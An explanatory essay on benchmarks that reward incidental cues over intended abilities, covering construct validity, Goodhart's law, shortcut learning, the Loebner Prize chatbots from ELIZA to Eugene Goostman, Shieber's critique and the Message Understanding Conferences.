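# Benchmarks That Reward Incidental Tricks Instead of the Ability They Claim to Measure

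## What does it mean for a test to reward the wrong thing?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nobody can directly observe how well a machine understands language or reasons about a problem, so benchmark makers choose tasks that seem to require the ability they want to measure and count the successes. This works as long as that ability is the main thing that raises the score. It goes wrong when something else also raises the score, such as a phrase that tends to appear in correct answers or scoring software that accepts a false report of success. A system can then score highly without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

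### The basic terms

A driving test is a benchmark for drivers. An examiner takes every candidate round the same streets, marks faults on a standard sheet and passes anyone with few enough of them. The test's intended ability, meaning what its makers say the score measures, is safe driving on any road. The fixed route is an incidental feature, a property of the test that affects the score but is not part of the intended ability. A learner who rehearses that one route until every junction is familiar has found a shortcut, a way of scoring well that relies on incidental features and fails once someone removes them. The test's construct validity is the degree to which a pass reflects safe driving rather than knowledge of the route. If the driving schools in a town publish their pass rates side by side, the list is a leaderboard. In AI, a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark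 score or by votes.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts how buyers used benchmarks to choose computers before researchers used them to rank algorithms. It describes a modern benchmark as a dataset plus a metric (a way of summarising performance as a single number) that a research community adopts for comparing methods. The community also treats the pair as representing some task or ability, and most of the trouble comes from that assumption. Leaderboards added competition. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page for *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2025 book by Moritz Hardt, summarises the recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, let the builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

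A model can do well on a test without learning the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. At least three rules would have solved the original test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nobody could tell from the test score which rule the network had learned. Randomly splitting one dataset into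 training and test sets makes this problem hard to avoid, because an accidental pattern in the training set usually appears in the test set too.

Animals also pass tests by using unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these were smelling the paint instead. (The researchers heard the story by personal communication, so it serves better as illustration than as evidence.) In a medical case, a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

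Construct validity is a term from psychological testing, where researchers had to ask whether a questionnaire about personality, for example, measured personality at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test targets. The review divides GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into a target (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to word problems) and a metric (whether each answer exactly matches the official one). A weak connection between any of these weakens the claim that a high score shows mathematical reasoning. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) gives the everyday example of LinkedIn telling players of its puzzle games that they are smarter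 than 95% of CEOs. LinkedIn measures how quickly people solve a puzzle, and even a perfectly accurate time may be a poor guide to who is smarter.

Nobody has a tool for measuring construct validity. Raji and colleagues quote Bowman and Dahl, who knew of no simple test that would settle whether a benchmark is a valid measure. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that ran until March 2026.

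### Goodhart's law

A score that tracks an ability well today may stop doing so once people start working to raise it. Economists saw this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, and each bank chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his paper on British monetary management in a bibliography as the first reference to what became Goodhart's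 law. In an encyclopedia entry titled *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's entry credits this to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities and draws on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more people expect every student to get one.

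The popular wording of Goodhart's law is a maxim about targets in general, while Goodhart was describing a correlation that fails under pressure. As the blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, a central-bank economist could hardly have meant that targets are a bad idea as such. Goodhart's version is more useful for benchmarks. Among learner drivers who have never seen the test route, passing the test may correlate closely with safe driving. Once driving schools compete on pass rates, they will keep whatever raises the rate, including drilling the route. The old correlation is then a poor guide to how safely their students drive. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind this kind of failure.

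Still, this is only a tendency. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measurement to Meaning* that training methods that raise scores across several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks nobody was targeting. Competition for a score can improve both the ability and the tricks, and the ranking alone does not show how much of the gain comes from each.

### What a cue is worth

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. In 70 of them one answer is noticeably longer, and the longer answer is right 90% of the time, perhaps because the question writers took more trouble to make the correct answer precise. The other 30 questions contain no such cue. A system that always picks the longer answer, and guesses when there isn't one, can expect to score

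0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, or 78%.

A system that picks answers by their length need not understand a single question, yet on a leaderboard it would rank next to a system that has the intended ability, ignores length and gets 80% of all questions right. With only 100 questions, luck alone typically moves each score by about four points, so on a fresh set of questions of the same kind, the system that relies on length would score higher roughly one time in three.

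Now the makers rewrite the 70 questions so that both answers have the same length. The cue-follower has to guess on every question and falls to 50%, while the able system stays at 80%. The gap between them grows from two points to thirty, although neither system has changed.

Real systems are seldom so pure. An able system may also have picked up the cue, and may follow it wherever it appears:

| System | Correct on the 70 cued questions | Correct on the 30 others | Score | Score without the cue |
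|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue, otherwise guesses | 63 | 15 | 78% | 50% |
| Has the ability, ignores the cue | 56 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| Has the ability, follows the cue where it can | 63 | 24 | 87% | 80% |

The system in the bottom row leads the original ranking by seven points over a rival with exactly the same ability, and loses all seven when the cue is removed. A drop therefore shows that a system was using the cue, but its ability has to be judged from the score that remains. Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that resembled the system in the top row. It appeared to have learned to reason, but its score dropped to chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the dataset.

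### Four different accusations

When people learn that a system has beaten a test by a trick, they often draw conclusions about the test, the system, its developer and the limits of the technology all at once. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

A test's flaws are in its questions and scoring. The 100-question test was flawed before any system took it, and it would still be flawed if every system ignored the cue. How much a flaw matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the results. Salaudeen and colleagues treat validity as a property of the claim as much as of the test. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Discarding the test because it can't support the claim about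 expert-level reasoning would also discard its evidence about linear algebra.

Whether a system uses a shortcut depends on how it arrives at its answers, and a shortcut doesn't imply bad intent. The network couldn't have learned from the pictures of stars and moons that shape was what mattered. The X-ray case suggests that developers can be as surprised by a shortcut as anyone else.

Cheating requires breaking a rule or concealing something from the people who rely on the score. Training a system on a stolen answer key is cheating, but a developer who exploits a gap in the published rules may have done nothing wrong, even if the resulting score is worthless as a measurement. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, took this view of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs that began in 1991. Shieber thought that the contest's design prevented any useful outcome,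 but also that its first winner, who had exploited a loophole in the rules, "heartily deserved to win".

Discovering that a system used a trick cancels the evidence its score seemed to provide, but does not show that the system lacks the ability. In the worked example, a score of 78 is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from the cue-follower as from the able system that ignores the cue, so it is hardly evidence either way. A score of 50 after the cue is removed is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing, provided that the revised test is otherwise fair. It may not be, because incidental features can lower scores as well as raise them. Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require. Such a model could look incapable of a wide range of tasks when its only problem is formatting.

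### Turing's imitation game

The most famous test of a machine by its performance comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think, which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The questions can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This figure is a forecast, though people sometimes quote it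 as the pass mark, and it sets a lower standard than the test does. If nobody could tell the machine from a person, the interrogator would be right 50% of the time. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is still telling them apart fairly often, and five minutes allows only a few questions, so a program could fulfil the prediction and still fail the test.

Turing recognised that the game might be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He therefore treated success as meaningful and failure as proving little. He spent much less time on the possibility that a machine might succeed by some means other than good imitation. He thought this unlikely to have "any great effect", declined to investigate the theory of the game, and assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the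 answers that a man would naturally give. That assumption is sensible for an open-ended conversation with a determined interrogator, but much less safe when the organisers of a contest restrict the topic and the questions a judge may ask.

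## How did simple chatbots win the early conversation contests?

A program can keep up a typed conversation without working out what a person would naturally say. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed this between 1964 and 1966 with ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. ELIZA built many of its replies out of the user's own sentences. Twenty-five years later, a program that used much the same tricks won the first Loebner Prize, and half the judges mistook it for a human.

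### ELIZA and PARRY

An exchange printed in Discover (1992) shows how ELIZA worked. The user types "You are afraid of me." The program searches for a word or phrase that it has a rule for and finds "you are". It keeps the rest, "afraid of me", changes "me" to "you", and attaches the result to a stock opening to produce "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you?" This procedure doesn't depend on what fear is, so the same rule would turn "You are made of cheese" into "Does it please you to believe I am made of cheese?" Other keywords trigger a reply that is almost entirely stock. For example, when the user mentions a father, the program returns a question about what else comes to mind about him. If it finds no keyword, it uses an all-purpose invitation to go on.

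Weizenbaum's best-known script had ELIZA play a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by repeating their statements back to them. Most people would seem odd or rude if they echoed every remark, but a Rogerian therapist would seem to be doing the job. People's reactions to ELIZA dismayed Weizenbaum. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that some practising psychiatrists believed the program could grow into an almost automatic form of therapy, and that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked to be left alone with it.

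The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby took the idea further with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY was more complex than ELIZA: it kept track of the conversation and its own simulated mood, gave angrier answers when provoked, and steered the talk towards a story about a bookmaker who hadn't paid up. Colby wanted to test a theory of paranoia by building it into a program and seeing whether experts could tell the program from a patient. In 1972, he and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. Shieber recounts that the psychiatrists did no better than chance.

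The usual explanation is that paranoid patients often ignore questions or answer with something irrelevant. In an ordinary conversation, an irrelevant answer is a good clue that a machine is replying, but not when the human patients answer the same way. Weizenbaum made this point with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as a patient does, "that is, not at all", and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody depends on a caricature of autism, but he was right that matching a character proves less when people expect less of it. The result was therefore weak support for Colby's theory of paranoia, because an evasive program built on a wrong theory might also pass the test.

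### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual contest based on Turing's game. He promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full version and a smaller prize each year for the best entry. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. A committee that included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine spent almost two years planning it.

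Epstein later wrote that the committee took great pains to protect the computers because it thought the programs were too inept to fool anyone for long. The committee settled on a restricted Turing test, in which the organisers limit the topic or the permitted questions so that programs have a chance. Each terminal was labelled with a single topic, and the judge had to keep to it. The programmers chose their own topics. Judges also had to respond naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Referees were present to enforce both rules.

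The committee also dropped Turing's pairing of one machine with one person. Epstein explained that each program would have needed a human opponent of comparable skill, which nobody could guarantee. Instead, ten judges would move between ten terminals, six connected to programs and four to people in a back room. The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes interviews in which each applicant chatted for a few minutes with ELIZA, running on a laptop with no wires attached, and then had to judge whether a person or a machine had been replying. More than half believed they had been chatting with a person.

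The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, before an audience of about 200. Rented equipment failed, and after almost two hours of repairs the organisers started with only two of the four people, which left eight terminals. They also shortened the conversations to meet reporters' deadlines. Shieber, one of the referees, says each lasted about seven minutes instead of the planned fifteen, though Seibel puts it at fourteen.

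Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line across the ranking to separate the supposed computers from the supposed people. The program with the best typical rank across the judges won the prize, and the line was used only to record each judge's mistakes. The judges knew in advance that at least two terminals were run by people and at least two by programs.

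The two people came first and second. The winning program, in third place overall, was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens, received $1,500. The dividing lines gave these results for the six programs:

| Program's topic | Judges who took it for human (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Whimsical conversation (Weintraub) | 5 |
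| Dissatisfactions in relationships (Colby, with Peter Colby) | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | 1 |
| Small talk | 0 |
| Burgundy wines | 0 |
| Dry martinis | 0 |

Weintraub's program was the only one that matched the newspaper headline "Computer fools half of human panel". The judges made eight mistakes in 60 verdicts on programs, or 13%, and five of the eight concerned the winner. On the other five programs they were wrong only 6% of the time. Most of the programs were easy to spot. The one about martinis could not say what gin is made from, and gave identical replies to consecutive questions. The one that played a seven-year-old girl answered a question about mathematics with "Acts are the way we make changes", and repeated it when asked about learning to read.

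The judges were no better at recognising people. Three of them took Cynthia Clay, a writer who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer (Seibel counts two). Those three mistakes were 15% of the 20 verdicts on people. One judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare, and Clay often quoted long passages verbatim. Epstein noted that her messages also raised suspicion because they appeared on the screen in a single burst, as a computer's output would, instead of letter by letter. Neither her knowledge nor the way her terminal displayed text had anything to do with whether she could hold a conversation.

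The audience followed the same conversations on large screens and did much better than the judges. Of the 77 people who handed in forms, only five labelled Weintraub's program human, while 61 called it a computer. Shieber reports a general view that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Epstein found that spectators who claimed such expertise ranked the terminals much as other spectators did. He suggested that the audience made fewer mistakes because its members could talk to each other and the judges could not.

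### How the rules helped the winner

The contest let programmers choose their topics so that their programs would need to know less, but Weintraub chose a topic that let his program, PC Therapist, make less sense. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it gave an old line about the weather, then repeated part of the judge's message with the pronouns swapped. When another judge asked whether it was repeating things for laughs, it replied that it was sorry but couldn't find its electronic organiser.

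Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A wine program that answers a question about grapes with a remark about rats has failed, but the same reply is acceptable from a program whose terminal is labeled whimsical conversation. Judges credit its apt replies and excuse its nonsense. Shieber called the entry unfalsifiable because no reply could count against it. He named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's simulated paranoid patient. Epstein reached a similar view. He told Discover that society tolerates nonsense from "wise men, poets, the mentally ill", and he later wrote that the program may have won for the wrong reasons, by playing a jester.

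The ban on trickery protected the program from the questions that would have exposed it. At the press conference after the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and the rules forbade it. The rules also forbade his second suggestion, asking the same question several times. Dennett, who sat on the contest's committee, had warned in 1985 that tacit limits on what judges may ask lead people to drastically overestimate computer systems. The contest made such limits explicit.

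The organisers also could not say exactly what the two rules allowed. At a meeting with the referees, someone proposed that a judge should ask only what one might ask a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. Shieber tried this out on the topic of Washington, DC. It is natural to ask whether the city has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket is plainly a trick. Asking whether there are many marmosets in Washington sounds odd. Asking whether there are many in the Washington zoo sounds fine, unless that changes the subject from Washington to marmosets, as one referee thought it did. During the contest itself, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and moved on, but the referees beside her worried about whether the question was still about Shakespeare.

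Imitating human typing gave the winner another advantage. The committee had argued for months over whether to let programs reproduce people's pauses, misspellings and backspaces. Weizenbaum and some others thought this trivial and irrelevant, but the committee left the choice to the programmers. Only Weintraub's program did it well. Another did it so badly that judges recognised it as a computer by its typing alone.

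Judges had to place the dividing line so that at least two terminals were on the human side. This would hardly have mattered with four people in the contest, but the equipment failures left only two. A judge who wrongly put one of those two people on the computer side then had to put at least one program on the human side. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight mistakes.

Epstein replied in a letter to another committee member that two of the ten judges had ignored the instructions and put only one terminal on the human side. Three of the five who mistook Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one of the real people, so they had not classed it as human merely to fill a place. In his view, the instructions could have forced only two of the mistakes. Shieber answered that he had claimed exactly two, and that PARRY's finesse explained the high rankings.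 Even if the instructions forced those two mistakes, the judges made the other six freely.

It is harder to say how much the topic itself contributed. Another program chose small talk, which is also a forgiving subject, and fooled nobody. Epstein thought that the replies from Weintraub's program related to what the judge had said more often than its rivals' replies did. The committee worried enough about the label to favour programs with clear subjects at the second contest, in December 1992. Weintraub won again with the topic "men vs. women". Shieber reports that the program still used its old strategy, so the whimsical label cannot have been essential, though the program faced only two rivals that year, down from five.

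### Loebner's defence

Loebner required only that the contest take place every year and that somebody win each time. Shieber considered this premature. He used a story about an imaginary flying prize in Leonardo da Vinci's day to warn that annual winners would merely refine the same tricks. Loebner answered that the certainty of a prize was the whole incentive, because entrants needed to know they were competing against each other and not against somebody's idea of a perfect program. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, because he expected their weaknesses to encourage other people to enter and beat them. He added that even a failed effort might prove unexpectedly useful.

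He also said that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test. Philosophers had discussed it for four decades, but nobody had held a public trial, and many practical questions about how to run one had never come up. This is a fair defence of the first contest, since the committee discovered, for example, that Turing had not said how many judges a machine must fool, or how often. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), Dennett called the Loebner contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test, but credited it with bringing unexpected observations to light.

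The drop to three programs in 1992 went against Loebner's prediction about better entrants. Numbers later recovered, to eight programs in 2001 and seventeen in 2019, the contest's last year. But the entrants were mostly hobbyists and independent programmers, and nobody ever won the $100,000 grand prize. Hutchens, who entered in 1996, thought the contest offered a challenge to people like him but not to researchers working on serious AI. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, called it an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop. Loebner replied that the contest would end when someone won the grand prize, and that Minsky would then owe the winner $100, which made him a co-sponsor.

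### What changed when judges could ask anything

The topic rule lasted for four contests. Education Week (1993) describes referees still walking around to monitor conversations on subjects such as abortion, custom cars and bad marriage. Weintraub won the third contest as well. In 1994 he lost to Thomas Whalen, whose program, TIPS, looked up prepared answers to questions about a particular subject. That is close to the task in a contest with one topic per terminal, and Whalen's approach was arguably less of a trick than Weintraub's. Hutchens considered Whalen's more sophisticated.

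Loebner then wanted changes to the rules that the committee found objectionable, and the committee disbanded. The 1995 contest had no restrictions, so judges could raise any subject, ask trick questions and type gibberish. The judges all worked in or around the computer industry, most of them as journalists, and knew what to look for. The programs did considerably worse than in earlier years, as one would expect if the old rules had helped them. But the organisers had changed both the rules and the kind of judge, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. Loebner later opposed topic restrictions, arguing that they allowed a program with a well-chosen topic to beat a cleverer program.

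For the open contest, Whalen wrote a character who would have little to say about most subjects. The character was barely literate, so he read no books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he missed the evening's television. In conversation, he said that he cleaned offices at a university and that his boss suspected him of stealing a radio. Whalen hoped judges would ask about the theft, because he had written answers to the likely questions.

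The program was convincing when judges asked about its character's story. It could name the building that the character cleaned and explain why the boss was angry. The story also happened to make some of its mistakes seem plausible. When the character complained of a bad stomach and a judge asked whether he was taking Pepto, a stomach medicine, the program answered "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life." It had apparently responded to the word "taking", but a judge could assume that the character was preoccupied with theft. When judges asked about anything outside the story, the program could answer only "Huh?" or "Beats me", and it lost to Weintraub's program.

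Hutchens reports several lessons that Whalen drew from the defeat. Judges preferred to introduce their own subjects and seldom took up the program's. They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality, but did not treat that as a sign of intelligence. Even after the label "whimsical" had gone, they disliked hearing "I don't know" and were more comfortable with an irrelevant remark. Whalen refused to use irrelevant remarks, and thought that this was why he kept finishing behind Weintraub.

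### Hutchens's entries

Jason Hutchens entered two programs in the 1996 contest and described them as nothing more than "glorious hacks". He gave himself the month of February to build the more serious one, HeX. Weintraub and others had worked on their programs for years, and Hutchens argued that if a month's work could beat them, something was wrong with the contest.

Hutchens began by reading the transcripts of every previous contest. He found that the clearest sign of a program was that it repeated itself word for word, so HeX would never use the same reply twice. Long answers seemed more human than short ones. Most questions began with a word such as "what" or "where", which made it easy to cut out the rest and put it into a template. If asked "What is a glooble?", the program could say that it didn't know what a glooble is. The man whom judges had ranked the most human participant in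 1994 had written in an article that being moody and rude helped, so Hutchens gave HeX a personality based on his own.

HeX tried a series of methods on each sentence and used the first that worked:

1. It searched for keywords and gave a stored reply that it had not used before.
2. It checked for the tricks that judges had played on earlier programs, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
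3. It asked MegaHAL, Hutchens's other entry, to make up a sentence, and used it if it contained at least two of the judge's keywords.
4. It put the judge's own words into one of several hundred templates.

If all of these failed, HeX might accuse the judge of bad grammar.

MegaHAL built sentences using a Markov chain, in this case a record of which words tend to follow each pair of words in a collection of text. After "the cat" it might add "sat", then look up what usually follows "cat sat". The sentences were mostly nonsense. Hutchens entered MegaHAL on its own for fun, expecting it to come last, and admitted he had "rather deviously" trained it on transcripts of past Loebner contests.

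HeX won. The month Hutchens spent on it understates the work involved, because MegaHAL already existed, but the result supports his complaint that the contest rewarded something other than progress in understanding language. His method also shows why allowing unrestricted questions had not removed the shortcuts. Judges could now type anything, but they tended to try the same few things. Entrants could find these in the published transcripts, and Hutchens had prepared for them. An arithmetic question that exposed a program in 1995 would get a witty reply in 1996.

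### Eugene Goostman

The most widely reported success of this kind came on 7 June 2014, at an event that Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with five programs and with hidden people. A third of the judges took one program, Eugene Goostman, for a human. Warwick announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. He acknowledged earlier claims but said that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any other, independent verification, and no topics set in advance.

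Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen had begun work on the program in 2001. Its character is a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a father who is a gynaecologist. Veselov explained that a boy of that age knows some things but not everything. The boy is also writing in a second language, so a judge can attribute clumsy sentences to his English, gaps in his knowledge to his age and changes of subject to both. Warwick was right that the organisers had set no topic, but the programmers had used the character to restrict the conversation, as Whalen had done with his cleaner.

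Shieber, who had followed such contests for more than twenty years, rejected the announcement. The judges had identified Goostman correctly about two times in three, rather than the half expected from guessing, and Warwick had treated Turing's 70% forecast as the pass mark. With 30 judges, the program needed to fool nine to meet that standard, and it fooled ten. Weintraub's program had already fooled a larger share in 1991, five judges out of ten, with the help of the topic rule, and Weintraub had advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test. Shieber thought ELIZA had arguably fulfilled the forecast in the 1960s.

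The conversations were also short. Each judge had five minutes to talk with a program and a person at the same time, and replies were often slow. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, estimated that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each. In so few exchanges, a program has little chance to give itself away by repeating its answers.

Shieber also objected that the program used the same methods as ELIZA: canned replies to keywords, swapped pronouns and vague answers when nothing else fitted. He illustrated this with a conversation between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Goostman. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program said it couldn't make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested between two and four, perhaps three. Later he asked it to answer straightforwardly how many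 legs an ant has, and it gave the same answer.

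## Must every limited test reward tricks?

In 2014, Eugene Goostman used much the same methods that had won in 1991, although the organisers had not restricted the topics. Shieber had argued twenty years earlier that adjusting the rules would not help. He thought the problem was holding a prize contest for machine intelligence when the technology was still so far from it.

### Shieber's dilemma

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

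1. A technology prize works only if its task is just beyond what people can currently build.
2. Unrestricted conversation is far beyond that (he was writing in the early 1990s).
3. Organisers must therefore restrict the test until programs have a chance.
4. Once they have restricted it that much, entrants do better in the near term by engineering for the restrictions than by studying intelligence.
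5. Any behavioural test of intelligence is therefore "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals".

Shieber took the first premise from the history of flight. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber thought the prize succeeded because its purpose was clear and its task was just out of reach. The Loebner committee itself accepted the second premise, which is why it restricted the contest. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute.

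Shieber argued, in part, that the committee restricted the domain, or subject area, when it should have restricted the task. Tasks in the same domain can differ in difficulty. In finance, for example, machines could already handle account withdrawals in 1991, but only people could reliably take dictation of a request to transfer funds. Shieber compared the topic rule to letting Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, build one that multiplied only even numbers, which would have been no easier. Similarly, a program that converses naturally about Burgundy needs nearly everything it would need to converse about anything else.

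Researchers in language processing already knew to restrict the task instead, for example to answering queries from a database. Shieber thought that this improved measurement but that the fourth premise still applied.

### Bigger springs

He illustrated the premise with an imaginary prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight of the year. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing in the twelve months before the next one, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress, much as Epstein said of conversation programs after the 1991 contest. Meanwhile, people studying anatomy and bird flight have learned things that will eventually matter, but none of it helps anyone jump higher.

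An invented example illustrates the effect of the yearly deadline. Suppose the highest score out of 100 wins a prize every year. An entrant who uses tricks scores 30 in the first contest and gains three points a year by refining them, up to a limit of 60. An entrant who does research scores 10 in the first contest and gains five points a year.

| Contest | Tricks | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 10 |
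| 6th | 45 | 35 |
| 11th | 60 | 60 |
| 12th | 60 | 65 |
| 15th | 60 | 80 |

The researcher loses ten contests in a row, ties the eleventh and wins every one after that. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much the entrant values later prizes. If a prize next year is worth 90% of the same prize today, the trickster's winnings are worth about 6.7 first-year prizes, and the researcher's are worth about 3.3, even if the contests continue forever. At that rate, tricks are the better choice even for someone who knows that the research will succeed, and real researchers can't be sure of that. If 99 entrants out of 100 did research, the one trickster would still win the first ten prizes, because only the top score counts.

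If the yearly prize were replaced with a single prize for the first score of 80, the tricks would earn nothing and research would win in the fifteenth year. Kremer's prize worked this way, and it took eighteen years for anyone to win it. This suggests that the yearly award caused much of the harm in Shieber's story, and that a restricted test can avoid that harm if the organisers set the winning score higher than tricks can reach. However, it is hard to know in advance how high that is.

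### The Message Understanding Conferences

Shieber's real example was the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of evaluations that a US Navy laboratory organised with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Research groups had to enter a system to attend. At the third conference, in 1991, the systems read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in an 18-slot form for each attack, with details such as the date, the target and the perpetrator. The main measures were recall, the share of the expected answers that a system got right, and precision, the share of its own answers that were right. If there are 100 answers to find and a system gives 80, of which 60 are right, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

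According to Shieber, entrants were abandoning sophisticated language processing for keyword spotting and template matching. The research institute SRI International fits his description well. Its 1991 entry, TACITUS, tried to interpret each whole text. It had the highest precision of any system, but its recall was mediocre and it took 36 hours to process 100 messages. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues explain in *FASTUS* that only about a tenth of the text mattered for the task, and that TACITUS spent much of its time on the rest. For the 1992 conference they built a simpler system. They named it FASTUS, a slightly rearranged acronym for "Finite State Automaton Text Understanding System", but said that it did not understand text.

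Hobbs and colleagues described the 1992 entry in a paper for the conference. FASTUS worked in four steps:

1. It searched each sentence for any of 253 trigger words, such as "hostage".
2. It grouped the words into short phrases, such as "the newly elected president".
3. It compared the phrases with 95 patterns, such as "killing of" followed by a person, and filled in the matching slots.
4. It merged records that seemed to describe the same attack.

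The method made mistakes that a human reader would not. One report described a driver who escaped a bombing unscathed, and also an attack on the home of Francisco Merino, El Salvador's vice president-elect. FASTUS merged the two and recorded Merino as the driver.

FASTUS's patterns performed well for the limited time available to develop them. In its first blind test, on 6 May 1992, the system had 8% recall and 42% precision. After three and a half weeks of adjustments, it reached 44% recall and 55% precision in the official evaluation, and it processed 100 messages in less than 12 minutes. Only General Electric's system did significantly better, with 62% recall and 53% precision, after more than five years of development.

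The organisers' own account partly contradicts Shieber. He was right about the pressure on entrants, but the crudest methods did not win. Sundheim and Chinchor (1993), in *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences*, report that pattern matching had succeeded in 1991 only in combination with linguistic methods. Two systems that used no linguistic processing barely improved the following year. FASTUS itself used small grammars to find its phrases. However, Sundheim and Chinchor also admitted that entrants needed discipline to resist "quick solutions". Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993), in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, found that five of the fifteen systems in 1991 used pattern matching alone, three of them because their builders had run out of time to include the linguistic component they had planned.

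*Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman and Sundheim, 1996) describes how the planners of the sixth conference proposed three tests of deeper understanding because they were worried about shallow pattern matching. Systems would have to identify which phrases referred to the same thing, which sense of each word the writer meant, and how the parts of a sentence fitted together. When volunteers tried to mark up a short newspaper article by hand, they found problems with the definitions of all three tasks. Only the first task was kept, and it remained hard to specify. To test the deeper ability directly, people had to agree on what it consisted of.

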